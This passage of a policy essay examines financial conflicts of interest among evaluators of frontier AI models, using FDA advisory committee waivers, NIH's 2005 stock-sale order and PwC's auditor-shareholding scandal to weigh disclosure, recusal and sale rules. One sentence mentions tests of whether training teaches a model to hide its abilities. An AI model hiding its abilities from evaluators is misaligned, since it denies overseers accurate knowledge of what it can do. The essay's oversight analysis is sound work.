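Neither study shows that money changed anyone's mind. A company may invite a doctor onto its advisory board because she already likes its drug, and an investor may buy shares for the same reason. Selling equity should help if the equity causes the bias. But if the equity mostly goes to people who already admire the company, they will probably still admire it after they sell, and only recusal would keep that view out of the result. Former lab employees may well both hold equity and admire the lab.

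Other studies found less evidence of bias. In a 2009 study for FDA, the consultancy ERG extended Lurie's analysis to 2008 and found no statistically significant link between members' ties to the sponsor and votes for it. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found little significant evidence that members voted in their financial interests. Members' expertise and links to advocacy groups did more to explain their votes. On balance, the evidence suggests a modest bias that appears with some kinds of tie but not others and is strongest where a member depends on one company.

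### Equity in one lab or in several

Pham-Kanter suggested two explanations for the difference between members with one tie and members with several. Those with several ties may depend less on any one company, or they may have been different from the start, perhaps more expert or more skeptical (Relias Media). If the first explanation is right, an evaluator with equity in several labs may be less of a worry than Judith, whose only stake is in Lab A.

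Suppose a colleague of Judith's owns $100,000 of stock in each of Labs A, B and C, and the three labs compete for a contract that would raise the winner's share price by 1 percent. The colleague gains $1,000 whichever lab wins, so she has no financial reason to prefer one, whereas Judith gains only if Lab A wins.

This balance disappears when the work is not a competition. If an evaluator finds that frontier models in general can help someone build a weapon, the government may regulate all three labs, and the colleague could lose money on every holding. Someone who owns a little of every lab benefits when the whole industry does well. Lurie's result for ties to competitors is consistent with that kind of bias, though it came from drug advisers and has other explanations.

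The number of holdings is also a poor guide to how balanced they are. If Judith added $1,000 of Lab B stock to her $800,000 in Lab A options, she would have ties to two labs but almost the same incentives as before. Pham-Kanter warned that a doctor with one tie might seek out others to look like an unbiased expert. An evaluator could add a second tie in minutes by buying shares in a publicly traded lab.

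Subpart 3.11 does not distinguish between one stake and several. A firm that wanted to rely on an evaluator's balanced holdings would have to argue either that the holdings could not impair her impartiality on that task or that the agency should approve a mitigation plan. Either argument would require the size of each holding as well as the company's name.

### The limit on waivers

Congress tightened the rules for FDA advisers in a 2007 law. Starting that October, an adviser with a financial interest in the outcome could take part only if FDA decided her expertise was essential, and the law limited how many waivers FDA could grant. FDA also lowered its limit on the combined interests it would waive from $100,000 to $50,000, according to Policy & Medicine, a trade blog.

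GAO gives the waiver limit as 95 percent in fiscal year 2008, falling by five points a year to 75 percent in 2012. FDA put the 2012 limit at 11.5 percent of members, according to Policy & Medicine's *FDA User Fee Acts* (2012). These figures are consistent if GAO's percentages are shares of the earlier waiver rate. On that reading, FDA had been granting waivers to about 15.3 percent of members before the law and had to cut that rate by a quarter in five years. GAO's earlier review of 83 meetings in 2004 and 2006 supports this reading. It found that about 16 percent of panel members had received at least one conflict-of-interest determination (The Gray Sheet's *Advisory panel conflicts*).

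Waivers became less common, but FDA had trouble filling its committees. As many as 24 percent of seats were empty at one point in fiscal year 2012, according to the Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*. Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts* described recruitment as a persistent problem that had worsened since the law. Some of the empty seats would have been vacant even without the law, while FDA looked for replacements.

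Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise dropped sharply after the law effectively excluded people with conflicts. An independent review commissioned by FDA had warned that conflict-free committees would be expensive and slow to assemble, and perhaps impossible in some fields (The Tan Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says*). Lurie's data suggest otherwise for at least some subjects. Seven of his 16 committees kept their conflict rate at or below 20 percent, which he and his colleagues took as a sign that FDA could find experts without conflicts if it tried hard enough.

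Congress removed the limit in 2012, but waivers stayed rare. From fiscal year 2015 to 2024, FDA granted them to no more than about 4 percent of participants in any year, so the limit cannot explain the low rate in those years. FDA's own dollar ceiling, a habit of inviting people with fewer ties, or fear of criticism may explain it better. The search for experts continued after the repeal. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)* asked whether FDA should exclude a specialist who helped run a trial for a rare disease if she is one of the few experts in the world.

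#### FDA policy in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, FDA announced that it would remove industry representatives from its advisory committees where the law allowed. This did little to reduce conflicts of interest among voting members, because the representatives openly represent industry and do not vote. FDA also held five "expert panels" that year, which its officials say are not subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law governing agencies' use of outside advisers. GAO did not review how FDA checked the panelists' finances.

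*FDA should do more to protect adcoms from conflicts, GAO says* (Serebrov, 2026) reported that by March 2026 many of the regular committees had not met for a few years. Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner after Marty Makary, restored their routine use that summer. In July, a committee on compounding (the mixing of drugs by pharmacists) considered several peptides, short chains of amino acids that some clinics sell as treatments. Seven of its members had ties to peptide businesses, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026). RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest.

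The committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Without a record of how each member voted, nobody can conclude that the ties decided the result. But a few conflicted members can matter in a close vote, regardless of what Lurie found about the larger margins of 2001 to 2004.

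On 30 September, the FDA began a nationwide campaign to recruit scientists and consumer representatives for its advisory committees, in fields from cancer to medical devices (FDA 2026).

Kanter and Mankowitz's *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (2026) covers nearly 240 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. HealthDay's *FDA Patient, Consumer Reps Often Tied To Pharma-Funded Groups* (2026) reports that at almost 40 percent of those meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in an organization that received drug company money, often without disclosing the tie. Federal ethics law does not require these representatives to step aside, because the money goes to the organization.

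### The NIH order to sell

NIH took a different approach in 2005, after congressional hearings exposed potential conflicts among its scientists. On 3 February its parent department, HHS, issued an interim rule, *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct and Financial Disclosure Requirements* (2005). The rule banned NIH staff from consulting for drug and biotechnology companies and ordered many of them to sell all their stock in such companies. According to The Scientist's *NIH bans all consulting*, the sale order covered senior officials, people with authority over grants or contracts, and most of the scientists in NIH's own laboratories.

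The NIH order applied to these people because of their positions, whether or not they worked on a particular company's drug. Subpart 3.11 depends instead on the tasks a person performs. A rule based on positions is simpler, since nobody has to work out which companies a project might affect, but it also forces people to sell shares that would never have influenced their work.

A group of senior NIH scientists objected, and in August the department narrowed the order. Both versions kept the consulting ban:

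| | February 2005 | August 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to sell | About 6,000 staff | About 200 senior staff, with their spouses and minor children |
| What they had to sell | All stock in affected companies | Stock above $15,000 in any one affected company |
| Other staff | Limited to $15,000 per company | Sale only if a review found a potential conflict |
| Extra disclosure | | About 6,000 staff |

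MDedge, a medical news site, reported that NIH would not ask the remaining employees, about 12,000 people, to disclose specific stock holdings. The final rule (HHS, 2005) also let senior staff keep up to $50,000 in funds that specialize in the affected industries. According to NIH, senior staff were the director and deputy director, their direct subordinates, the heads of NIH's institutes and some other leaders. The deadline for selling was 30 January 2006, five months after publication.

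Agres reports in *NIH eases ethics rules* that the leader of the protesting scientists expressed relief. NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, still called the final rule stringent and said it was meant to protect NIH's integrity while letting the agency attract and retain the best scientists.

His remark shows that management worried about recruitment, but not what effect either version had. The stricter one lasted less than seven months, which is probably too short to separate its effect on resignations from ordinary turnover. NIH introduced the stock and consulting restrictions together, so it would also be hard to tell whether people left because of the stock sales or because they could no longer earn consulting fees. An AI agency that copied the 2005 order should not assume that experts would stay or that they would leave.

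When NIH relaxed its 2005 sale order, it also kept the consulting ban, the restriction that later evidence supports best. The ban would rule out a paid seat on a drug company's advisory board, which is the tie that Pham-Kanter linked most strongly to favorable votes.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

Pham-Kanter's finding about ties to a single company supports treating vested equity in the lab under test as a serious conflict, even if the holder is sure she is fair. An agency that lets a conflicted AI evaluator work could follow FDA's waiver practice and publish the size of her stake and its reasons for the waiver before the work starts.

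The findings on votes apply much less well to AI evaluators, because drug advisers judge evidence that other people have produced. The sponsor runs the trials, FDA staff review them, and the advisers debate the results in public. An AI evaluator usually produces the evidence herself, so her bias can affect the data before anyone else sees them.

A drug committee's size also limits the influence of any one member. A typical meeting in Lurie's study had nine members and four voting consultants. If one of those 13 people has a 69 percent chance of voting for the drug instead of 60 percent, the expected number of favorable votes rises by 0.09. Judith, by contrast, could reverse the result of a comparison by persuading her colleagues to change the weight of one skill. Lurie could also exclude the conflicted members and recount the votes. An agency that discovered Judith's options after the tests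 would have to repeat the work, because it could not remove the effect of her choices.

A large group offers less protection when many of its members have the same tie, as the COX-2 vote showed. This could easily happen on an AI team, because its members can have come from only a few frontier labs.

The NIH order is harder to copy for AI labs because options in a private lab may have no buyer. Many drug companies' shares trade on a stock exchange, so NIH staff could meet a five-month deadline. NIH's distinction between a small group that must sell and a larger group that must disclose is more useful. But NIH divided the groups by seniority, and in model testing a junior engineer may make the choices that matter most. An AI version should put whoever designs the tests and interprets the results in the stricter group.

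FDA's safeguards were not designed to prevent drug companies from paying advisers after a meeting. The magazine Science examined payments to doctors who had advised FDA on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014, and found that many had received money or research support after the meetings. AI evaluators who hope to join a lab have a similar interest in future payment.

FDA can also hear from conflicted experts without giving them a vote. It invites guest speakers to present scientific information, and may let one with a conflict speak without a formal waiver if she acknowledges the interest at the meeting. An agency could similarly ask Judith to comment on finished tests that other people had designed and run, with her options disclosed to everyone in the room. The agency would learn some of what she knows about how Lab A's models fail, and the people writing the final recommendation could give her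 comments less weight. If she were a covered employee, though, her firm would still need an approved mitigation plan.

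## PricewaterhouseCoopers in 2000: auditors who held shares in their clients

The FDA and federal contractors both rely on self-reporting, and a case from accounting is a rare large test of how well that works. In 1999 PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) asked roughly 39,000 staff whether they had held investments that were off limits because of the firm's audit work. It then compared the answers of 400 of them with their tax returns and account statements. Most of the partners in that group had left something out.

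### The ban on shares in audit clients

Investors rely on auditors to check a company's accounts, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires audit firms to be independent of their clients. Under the rule in force in 1999, a firm was not independent if it or any "member" of it had a direct financial interest in the client, such as shares or options, however small. The rule barred indirect interests only above about 5 percent of the holder's net worth, so an auditor could own shares in a mutual fund that held some of a client's stock, provided that neither the fund nor its adviser was also a client.

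The word "member" covered far more people than the audit team. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Proceedings and Opinion and Order Pursuant to Rule 102(e)* (1999), it included every partner in the firm, every professional employee who did any work for the client, and every manager in an office that did a significant part of the audit. The holdings of a spouse, live-in partner or dependent counted too. A tax partner in Denver broke the rule if she owned one share in a company that her Boston colleagues audited, even if she had never done any work for that company.

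The auditors' rule was stricter than Subpart 3.11 but simpler in one way, because nobody had to decide whether a holding "could impair" the holder's judgment.

### What the staff reported

The case began in December 1997, when two regional heads at the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand received an anonymous letter alleging that a tax associate in Tampa had bought stock in three audit clients he worked for. Coopers merged with Price Waterhouse in July 1998 to form PwC. In January 1999 the SEC found that three Coopers professionals had owned securities of clients they served, and that the firm's retirement plan had owned securities of 45 clients. PwC neither admitted nor denied the findings. It accepted a censure and agreed to create a $2.5 million education fund and to let an outsider supervise an internal review (SEC 1999). PwC told its partners that the Tampa violations were "aberrant".

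The SEC appointed Jess Fardella, a New York lawyer, to supervise the review. On 3 March 1999 PwC emailed a form to 39,424 people, asking them to report every violation since the last firm-wide check in 1997, including those they had since corrected. PwC warned in bold capitals on the form that a false answer could lead to criminal charges and that staff might have to produce brokerage statements and testify under oath. About half replied by the deadline. In a third notice, PwC threatened to dismiss the few who still had not replied.

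The SEC released the results on 6 January 2000. *Report of the Internal Investigation of Independence Issues at PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (Fardella, Hollander-Blumoff and colleagues, 2000) gives a total of 8,064 reported violations by 1,885 people. Partners made up 7 percent of the staff but accounted for 81 percent of the violations, partly because the ban was broader for them and partly because they had more money to invest. Of the 2,698 partners, 1,301 (48 percent) reported at least one violation. So did 31 of the 43 partners on the firm's two senior leadership bodies and all 12 regional partners who helped run the independence program, one of whom reported 38.

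The total makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was. Someone who owned five funds from the same company had five violations, and nobody recorded what the holdings were worth. Most of the people involved had done no work for the client whose shares they held. About 60 had worked on an audit while they or their families had a forbidden interest in the client or an affiliate. The investigators did not study whether this had affected any audit, but they found no sign that it had, and the SEC let the affected clients' filings proceed. The case is therefore much better evidence about whether staff disclose their holdings than about whether those holdings bias their work.

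### What the random check found

A computer picked 200 partners and 200 other staff from those who had answered. They had to submit three years of tax returns, records of loans, and statements for every securities account that they, their spouses or their dependents held. PwC's lawyers blacked out the names, and teams of PwC auditors recorded each investment and checked it against the firm's lists of clients and related companies. Fardella's team then repeated the work on 30 of the files and found four violations that the auditors had missed.

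The check found that 155 of the 200 partners, or 77.5 percent, had at least one violation they had not reported. Those who had reported something were no more thorough than those who had reported nothing:

| Partners in the sample | Number | Had an unreported violation |
|---|---|---|
| Had reported at least one violation | 83 | 65 (78%) |
| Had reported none | 117 | 90 (77%) |

Of the 117 partners who reported no violations, only 27 had none. The sampled partners reported 470 violations on the form and left out 1,105, so they disclosed about 30 percent of the total.

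Unreported violations were much less common among other staff. Of the 78 managers in the sample, 17 had them, and the 122 more junior employees had none. The rule was much looser for junior staff, who had to avoid investments only in the clients they worked for.

A covered employee's position under Subpart 3.11 is closer to the junior staff's than to the partners', because her duty to disclose depends on her task. The most relevant people in the sample are therefore the 16 who worked for a client while they had a forbidden interest in it or an affiliate. Twelve of them had failed to report at least one such interest. The group is small, but the result suggests that people overlook even the interests that matter most to their own work.

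Partners also reported more violations when the firm asked more seriously. In August 1998, PwC asked its partners whether they had sold the investments that the merger made off-limits, and 281 reported a violation. In March 1999, under SEC scrutiny, 842 reported violations that PwC attributed to the merger.

### Why people left things out

Fardella and colleagues blamed most of the failures on mistakes, carelessness and indifference to the rules, although at least one person admitted breaking them on purpose. The most common explanation, given for 3,545 of the reported violations, was that the person had not checked the list of restricted companies. People attributed 1,561 violations to misunderstanding the rules and 671 to not knowing what a spouse had bought. In interviews, some partners said they had relied on a broker or a secretary to check, or had filled in the form from memory.

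The lists were also hard to use. If a person searched for a company's name and left out the comma before "Inc.", the software could report no match. Users could avoid this by typing only the first word of the name, but some did not know that.

The merger made the problem worse because each firm's partners now also had to avoid the other firm's clients. PwC attributed 46 percent of the reported violations to the merger. But Fardella's team checked a sample of partners' files and found that about a quarter of these attributions were wrong, and that the merger accounted for only a third of the violations the sampled partners had not reported. Both firms clearly had the problem before they merged.

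PwC's old paperwork had helped to hide auditors' shares in clients. Staff could read the 1997 forms as covering only their current holdings, so someone who had sold a client's shares the day before could sign without mentioning them. In the offices that PwC examined, 1,022 of 12,496 forms were missing. One New York group had thrown away the forms that reported nothing and lost the rest.

Neither firm routinely checked that people had sold the shares they were told to sell. A Coopers tax partner with shares in audit clients said he had given them to his three adult children, and the firm accepted this. The Tampa investigation later found that he had given them to only one of the children.

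### Registers, automatic checks and sanctions

The SEC ordered PwC to keep a list of restricted companies and a database of its partners' securities. Partners had to report each purchase or sale within five business days, and PwC had to audit the portfolios of randomly chosen staff every year.

PwC's new system covered managers as well as partners, and its main change was that both had to report all their securities, whether or not they thought the rules allowed them. The system checked for conflicts by matching CUSIP numbers, the standard codes for individual securities in the United States, so a missing comma no longer mattered. If PwC took on a new audit client, the system would automatically send anyone who held its shares a notice to sell them, and follow up if the person did not confirm the sale. Auditors would compare the entries with brokerage statements and tax returns throughout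 the year, starting with senior management.

The planned sanctions ranged from a letter of admonishment to a fine, a smaller share in the firm or a request to resign. Before the random check began, PwC had caught six people failing to report violations, and five of them had already resigned or lost their jobs. The accounting profession's ethics committee also investigated a number of PwC professionals, according to *Closed independence matters*. The Journal of Accountancy reported that PwC spent $25 million upgrading its compliance system. That was about $640 for each of its 39,000 professionals.

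### A narrower rule

The scandal put the SEC under pressure to act. Congressman John Dingell asked in a letter what the agency was doing about auditors' independence, and its chief accountant responded in a memo, *Auditor Independence Initiatives* (Turner, 2000). The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, asked the other four "Big Five" accounting firms to examine their own past compliance. According to the Journal of Accountancy, he also promised to update the rules, partly because more partners' spouses were investing independently.

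The new rule took effect on 5 February 2001. It replaced "members" with "covered persons": the audit team; those who supervise the audit or can influence it; partners and managers who do at least ten hours of other work for the client; and the other partners in the lead audit partner's office. The tax partner in Denver could now keep her share, as long as she did fewer than ten hours of work for the company and had no influence over the audit.

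The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* also introduced a limited exception for some inadvertent breaches. Only firms that have quality controls and meet other conditions can use it, which gives firms a good reason to pay for controls.

*Critical of Special Report* (2000), a reader's letter in the Journal of Accountancy, quoted Levitt as calling the vast majority of PwC's violations minor and inadvertent, and argued that they would not break the proposed rules. This is plausible, since most of the people involved had done no work for the clients. But a narrower rule mainly gives people fewer things to report, without making them better at remembering what they own.

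PwC's quality controls for independence were found deficient again in 2024. On 28 March the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies, fined the firm $2.75 million and required it to review its policies and give its staff more training (PCAOB (2024)). The case shows that a large compliance system still needs outside inspection, but it is weak evidence about employees' shares because the regulator's order refers to the SEC's general test of independence, which also covers matters unrelated to staff investments.

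### What a contractor would need beyond a signed form

Clause 52.203-16 requires contractors to oversee compliance but does not specify how. The FAR drafters suggested using a list of affected organizations, which is roughly the method that failed at PwC.

It should work better for AI evaluators because the list would be much shorter. The violations that PwC's staff reported involved 2,159 companies, funds and other entities, while a contractor could list the frontier labs and their main investors on one page. Judith is also unlikely to forget her $800,000 in Lab A options. Still, one PwC partner reported his wife's stock in a client but forgot her options in the same client, though the options were worth more than 5 percent of the couple's net worth.

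AI specialists may also be less familiar with conflict rules than auditors are. PwC's audit partners averaged 2.8 unreported violations each, compared with 10.3 for its management consulting partners. Excluding one consulting partner who had 72, the consulting average was still about 8.5.

Stronger warnings would not be enough, because PwC's staff faced possible prosecution for false answers and still left out most of their violations. The threat of prosecution does little to help someone who has forgotten a holding or doesn't know that the rules cover it.

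A contractor could instead ask each evaluator to list all her family's investments in AI and technology companies, and have someone outside the project decide which ones matter. It could also ask for supporting documents and proof of any sale. A small firm such as Judith's could check everyone instead of a sample.

Evaluators might reasonably object to showing their brokerage statements to their employer. PwC's staff sent their records to an outside law firm, which removed the names before the auditors saw them. A contractor could have an outside reviewer read the statements and report only the holdings that affect the task.

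### Private stock

Even this would probably miss Judith's options. PwC's system covered publicly traded securities, and its checks relied on brokerage statements and tax returns. Options in a private lab usually appear in neither, because they are not in a brokerage account and she normally has nothing to report to the tax authorities until she exercises them. If she bought the shares, the purchase might affect her taxes that year, but the shares would probably pay no dividends, so they might not appear on her later returns until she sold them. Options made up only 26 of the 8,064 violations that PwC's staff reported. Perhaps few staff held options, but the random check was also poorly designed to find any that they had left out.

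An investment through a private fund is even harder to trace. Suppose an evaluator puts $50,000 into a partnership that exists only to buy Lab B stock. The annual tax form she receives lists the partnership's name and her share of any income, but it does not have to mention Lab B.

For former lab employees, work history is a better place to start. Fardella's team traced about a third of the audit-related violations involving staff's own stocks and funds to an earlier job, and concluded that the merged firms had not screened new recruits well enough. A contractor could ask each evaluator where she and her spouse have worked and what equity they received from each employer. Judith's tax records would show her salary from Lab A, so if she claimed to hold no equity, the reviewer could ask for her grant agreement and a current statement from the lab. If she said she had given up the options, Lab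 A could confirm that in writing.

A stock-market listing makes this only partly easier. Once a lab's shares trade publicly, those that an employee moves to a broker will appear on her statements, but her unexercised options and undelivered stock units may still appear only in the company's equity plan records.

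## How many evaluators would be left after recusal

Judith's firm could easily replace her if plenty of people knew how to test frontier models and had no stake in the labs. Nobody appears to have counted these people, or the evaluators who hold lab equity. The labs' share sales and the staff numbers at evaluation organizations still allow a rough estimate, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly recusal could exhaust the supply of evaluators.

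### Staff and equity at the labs

Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). It added an average of about 48 people a week. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Vals AI has roughly 30 after growing from eight this year, according to CNBC.

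Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimated that about 5,100 Anthropic employees, or 96 percent, held more than $1 million in stock at the IPO price, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026). If Judith's Lab A were Anthropic, her $800,000 in options would put her among the 4 percent of its staff with the smallest holdings.

Sacra, a research firm, gave a lower estimate of roughly 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million. It counted only vested equity and assumed a slightly lower valuation. Reuters could not verify either firm's estimate, because Anthropic's filing does not show what each person owns. The filing does report that holders of Anthropic options had total paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion was vested.

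Non-research staff also hold equity. In 2024 Anthropic advertised for an assistant to manage leaders' calendars and expense claims at a salary of $140,000 to $190,000, and described equity as "a major component" of the pay. Anthropic's stock-based pay expense had grown to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). That is more than $400,000 per employee, even at September's headcount, and it excludes restricted stock units, which the company had not yet started expensing. Now that Anthropic has listed, former employees should receive shares for any of these units whose time condition they met before leaving.

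### A rough count of evaluators with equity

The head of one nonprofit told NPR that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organizations. If there are 40, and they average 20 people each who design or run tests, the field has 800 evaluators.

Government institutes add fewer evaluators. CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for at most 40 people at $250,000 each in salary, benefits and office costs, with nothing left for computing. Its British counterpart has about eight times the budget, enough for at most 320 people on the same assumptions, but it also has to pay for computing and probably has far fewer. If governments and national laboratories have 200 evaluators between them, the total is 1,000.

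Nobody has published the share of evaluators who came from frontier labs. If it is between 10 and 30 percent, and between 50 and 90 percent of them still hold equity, then 50 to 270 evaluators hold equity. These percentages are guesses, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It also leaves out evaluators married to lab employees and those who directly own shares in a lab's big investors, such as Alphabet.

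The proportion must be much higher among people who have trained frontier models, since nearly all of them earned equity while learning how. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) expected some assessors to hold stakes for this reason.

The number of evaluators with equity could rise quickly. Hill's chief executive told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic during its growth because they knew what leaving would cost them, TRT Haber reported. Some may feel freer to leave now that they can sell their stock. If 2 percent of Anthropic's staff became evaluators, that would be 106 people, more than twice METR's staff, and almost all of them would have owned Anthropic stock.

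### When holders can sell

A stake that an evaluator can sell next month is a much smaller obstacle than one she has to keep for two years. OpenAI and Anthropic have both let current and former staff sell shares before a listing. OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares in August 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* (2026). Outside investors bought the shares in its two earlier offers. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) gives OpenAI's valuation at each sale. Anthropic's offer in April covered about 180 million shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

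| Tender offer | Value of shares | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4.66 billion | $380 billion |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion |

OpenAI's offers came 11 and then 10 months apart. At that pace, a former employee who became an evaluator at a random time would wait about five months on average for the next offer, and might not be able to sell everything then.

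People who sold early gave up a lot of money. Anthropic's April buyers paid $25.91 a share, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026), and the company priced its IPO at $83 seven months later, according to Mint. Someone who sold 10,000 shares in April received about $259,000 for stock worth $830,000 at the IPO price. A researcher who now refuses to sell may expect the price to keep rising, so her refusal is not evidence that she would skew a test result.

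Anthropic's former staff should be able to sell everything by November 2027, when the last general restrictions end. OpenAI's staff may have to wait longer. The company filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 but warned that "it may be a while" (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, 2026). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said it would be ready to list in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, il round da 20 miliardi frena dopo l’IPO di Anthropic* describes the listing as postponed to that year while OpenAI struggles to close a funding round. If OpenAI listed in mid-2027 with restrictions like Anthropic's, some of its former staff could not sell all their shares until mid-2028.

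### The recusal arithmetic

Suppose an agency can find 100 people qualified to test models from Lab A and Lab B. Thirty hold equity in Lab A only, 20 in Lab B only, ten in both and 40 in neither. The number left depends on the test and on whether the agency also excludes people with equity in a rival:

| Task | Left if only equity in a tested lab disqualifies | Left if equity in a rival also disqualifies |
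|---|---|---|
| Test Lab A's model | 60 | 40 |
| Test Lab B's model | 70 | 40 |
| Compare the two | 40 | 40 |

The looser rule would leave 20 more people to test Lab A and 30 more to test Lab B, but all of them hold stock in the other lab. They would make up a third of those eligible to test Lab A and 43 percent of those eligible to test Lab B. The rule would therefore remove people with a reason to be lenient but keep those with a reason to be harsh. Subpart 3.11 is broad enough to cover these rival holdings, as the earlier example of acceptance testing showed.

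The overlap between holdings matters more as the number of labs grows. Suppose an agency compares five labs, and 20 of its 100 evaluators hold equity in each. If the same 20 people hold equity in all five, 80 remain after recusal. If nobody holds equity in more than one lab, all 100 are recused. If the holdings are statistically independent, about 33 remain, because 0.8 to the fifth power is about 0.33. An agency that knows only what share of evaluators own stock in each lab cannot tell which case it faces, so it would have to ask each evaluator about all the labs at once.

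People who move between labs create overlap, which helps the agency, while those who spend their whole career at one lab reduce it. A firm could do this count before bidding on a contract, using anonymous disclosures, to find out whether it could staff the work.

#### Clearances and narrow specialisms

Some tests use classified information. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor a person for a security clearance, and the investigation can take months, so a firm often has to choose from people who are already cleared. If 20 of the 100 have the right clearance and a quarter of them specialize in biological weapons, only five people could do the work, even before anyone is recused.

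At the rates in the example, an average of two of the five evaluators would have no equity in either lab, but small groups vary widely. If each evaluator has a 40 percent chance of holding no equity, there is a 68 percent chance that fewer than three remain to compare the labs and an 8 percent chance that nobody does. If the group tests only Lab A under the looser rule, the chance of having fewer than three falls to 32 percent.

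These calculations assume that clearance, specialism and equity are unrelated, which is probably wrong. A biologist with a clearance is more likely to have spent her career at a national laboratory than at a frontier lab, so recusal may remove very few evaluators from tests of biological risks. It would remove more from tests of whether a lab's training methods teach a model to hide its abilities, because most people who have run that kind of training learned it at a frontier lab. They would also be the hardest to replace. An agency should therefore estimate its shortage separately for each type of test and use exceptions only where the shortage is real.

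The remaining experts may also be busy. If half of the 40 people without equity already work for other clients, an agency that needs five-person groups for a comparison can staff only four teams. The FDA had a similar problem with its advisory committees: nearly a quarter of the seats were empty at one point after Congress limited waivers.

### The people who remain

The 40 people without equity would mostly be academics, junior staff and people who have spent their careers at evaluation groups. They are likely to know less about the labs' methods, and they are not necessarily impartial.

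An academic may know more than a lab researcher about statistics or toxicology, and can usually publish without worrying about a stock price. But few universities can afford to train a frontier model, so she may not know where training tends to go wrong. She may also depend on a lab for research grants, free computing or jobs for her students. Subpart 3.11 lists research funding as a source of conflicts, so a firm that removed only shareholders would apply the rule too narrowly. If she wrote a well-known benchmark, her reputation also gives her a reason to recommend that the agency use it.

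Junior staff without equity may lack it only because they have not yet worked at a lab. Suppose a recent graduate thinks a harsh report on Lab A would cut her chance of a job there from 30 to 20 percent, and that the job would come with $600,000 in stock. By her estimate, the report would cost her $60,000 on average, more than the $44,000 Judith would lose if a bad result cut Lab A's share price by 5 percent. Subpart 3.11 covers job negotiations but does not clearly cover her hope of being hired.

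People who work for evaluation groups know more about testing but have their employers' interests to consider. Koivula and Tlaie proposed ending labs' direct payments to evaluators. Each large AI company would pay perhaps 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and periodically rotate them among the companies. This would make it harder for a lab to punish a critical evaluator by hiring someone else. An evaluator's own shares would still need a separate rule.

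Some organizations find experts without a financial stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect most of the company's directors and whose trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested" and to include experts in AI safety and national security. But disinterested evaluators may be harder to find, because testing a model can take several people with specific technical skills for months, while choosing directors takes a handful of people with good judgment.

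### Using experts who keep their equity

An agency could treat equity holders as informants who have no vote. Before a test begins, a team without equity could interview former employees of Lab A and Lab B separately and ask where each company's models tend to fail. Twenty interviews of three hours each, at $200 an hour, would cost $12,000. An informant could still hide a weakness, but people from the rival lab would have a reason to mention it, and the team could test any suggestion.

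Former employees usually owe their old lab a duty of confidentiality, so they may be able to describe common failures but not how the lab trained its latest model. If their advice informed a purchase, a contractor would also need an approved mitigation plan. Consulting them works best at the start of an evaluation, because an informant who sees the results may begin arguing about what they mean.

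Mixed teams would let evaluators who hold equity do more. Suppose the agency needs teams of five to compare Labs A and B. Full recusal leaves 40 people, enough for eight teams. If the agency required only three members of each team to be free of equity, the same 40 people and 26 equity holders could staff 13 teams. The equity holders would be useful only if the other three members controlled the choice of tests, the scoring and the conclusions. Koivula and Tlaie recommend the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person has to review each important decision. This takes more time, and the reviewers may not know enough to notice what an expert has left out. Adding one shareholder of each lab would not make a team neutral, because both may want AI in general to look safe.

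Publishing the holdings costs less than either method and lets other people judge the risk. The agency could list the size of each stake in broad bands. Some evaluators would refuse, since a public list of people with millions of dollars in stock could expose them to theft and criticism. The disclosure form would also have to record whether the shares have economic value. According to its registration statement, Anthropic planned to issue its employees Class E shares after its IPO, with limited voting rights and no economic rights. If the form recorded only whether someone owned Anthropic stock, it would wrongly count a person with just Class E shares as having a financial stake.

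### Making it easier to sell

A lab could reserve part of each tender offer for former employees who have become evaluators and let them sell all their equity. If 200 evaluators held an average of $2 million each, the total would be $400 million, less than 6 percent of OpenAI's August buyback, so the cost to the lab would be small. The lab should not be able to choose who qualifies, because it might offer a quick sale to friendly evaluators and make critics wait. The terms could give the same right to every former employee whom an agency or its contractor assigned to evaluation work.

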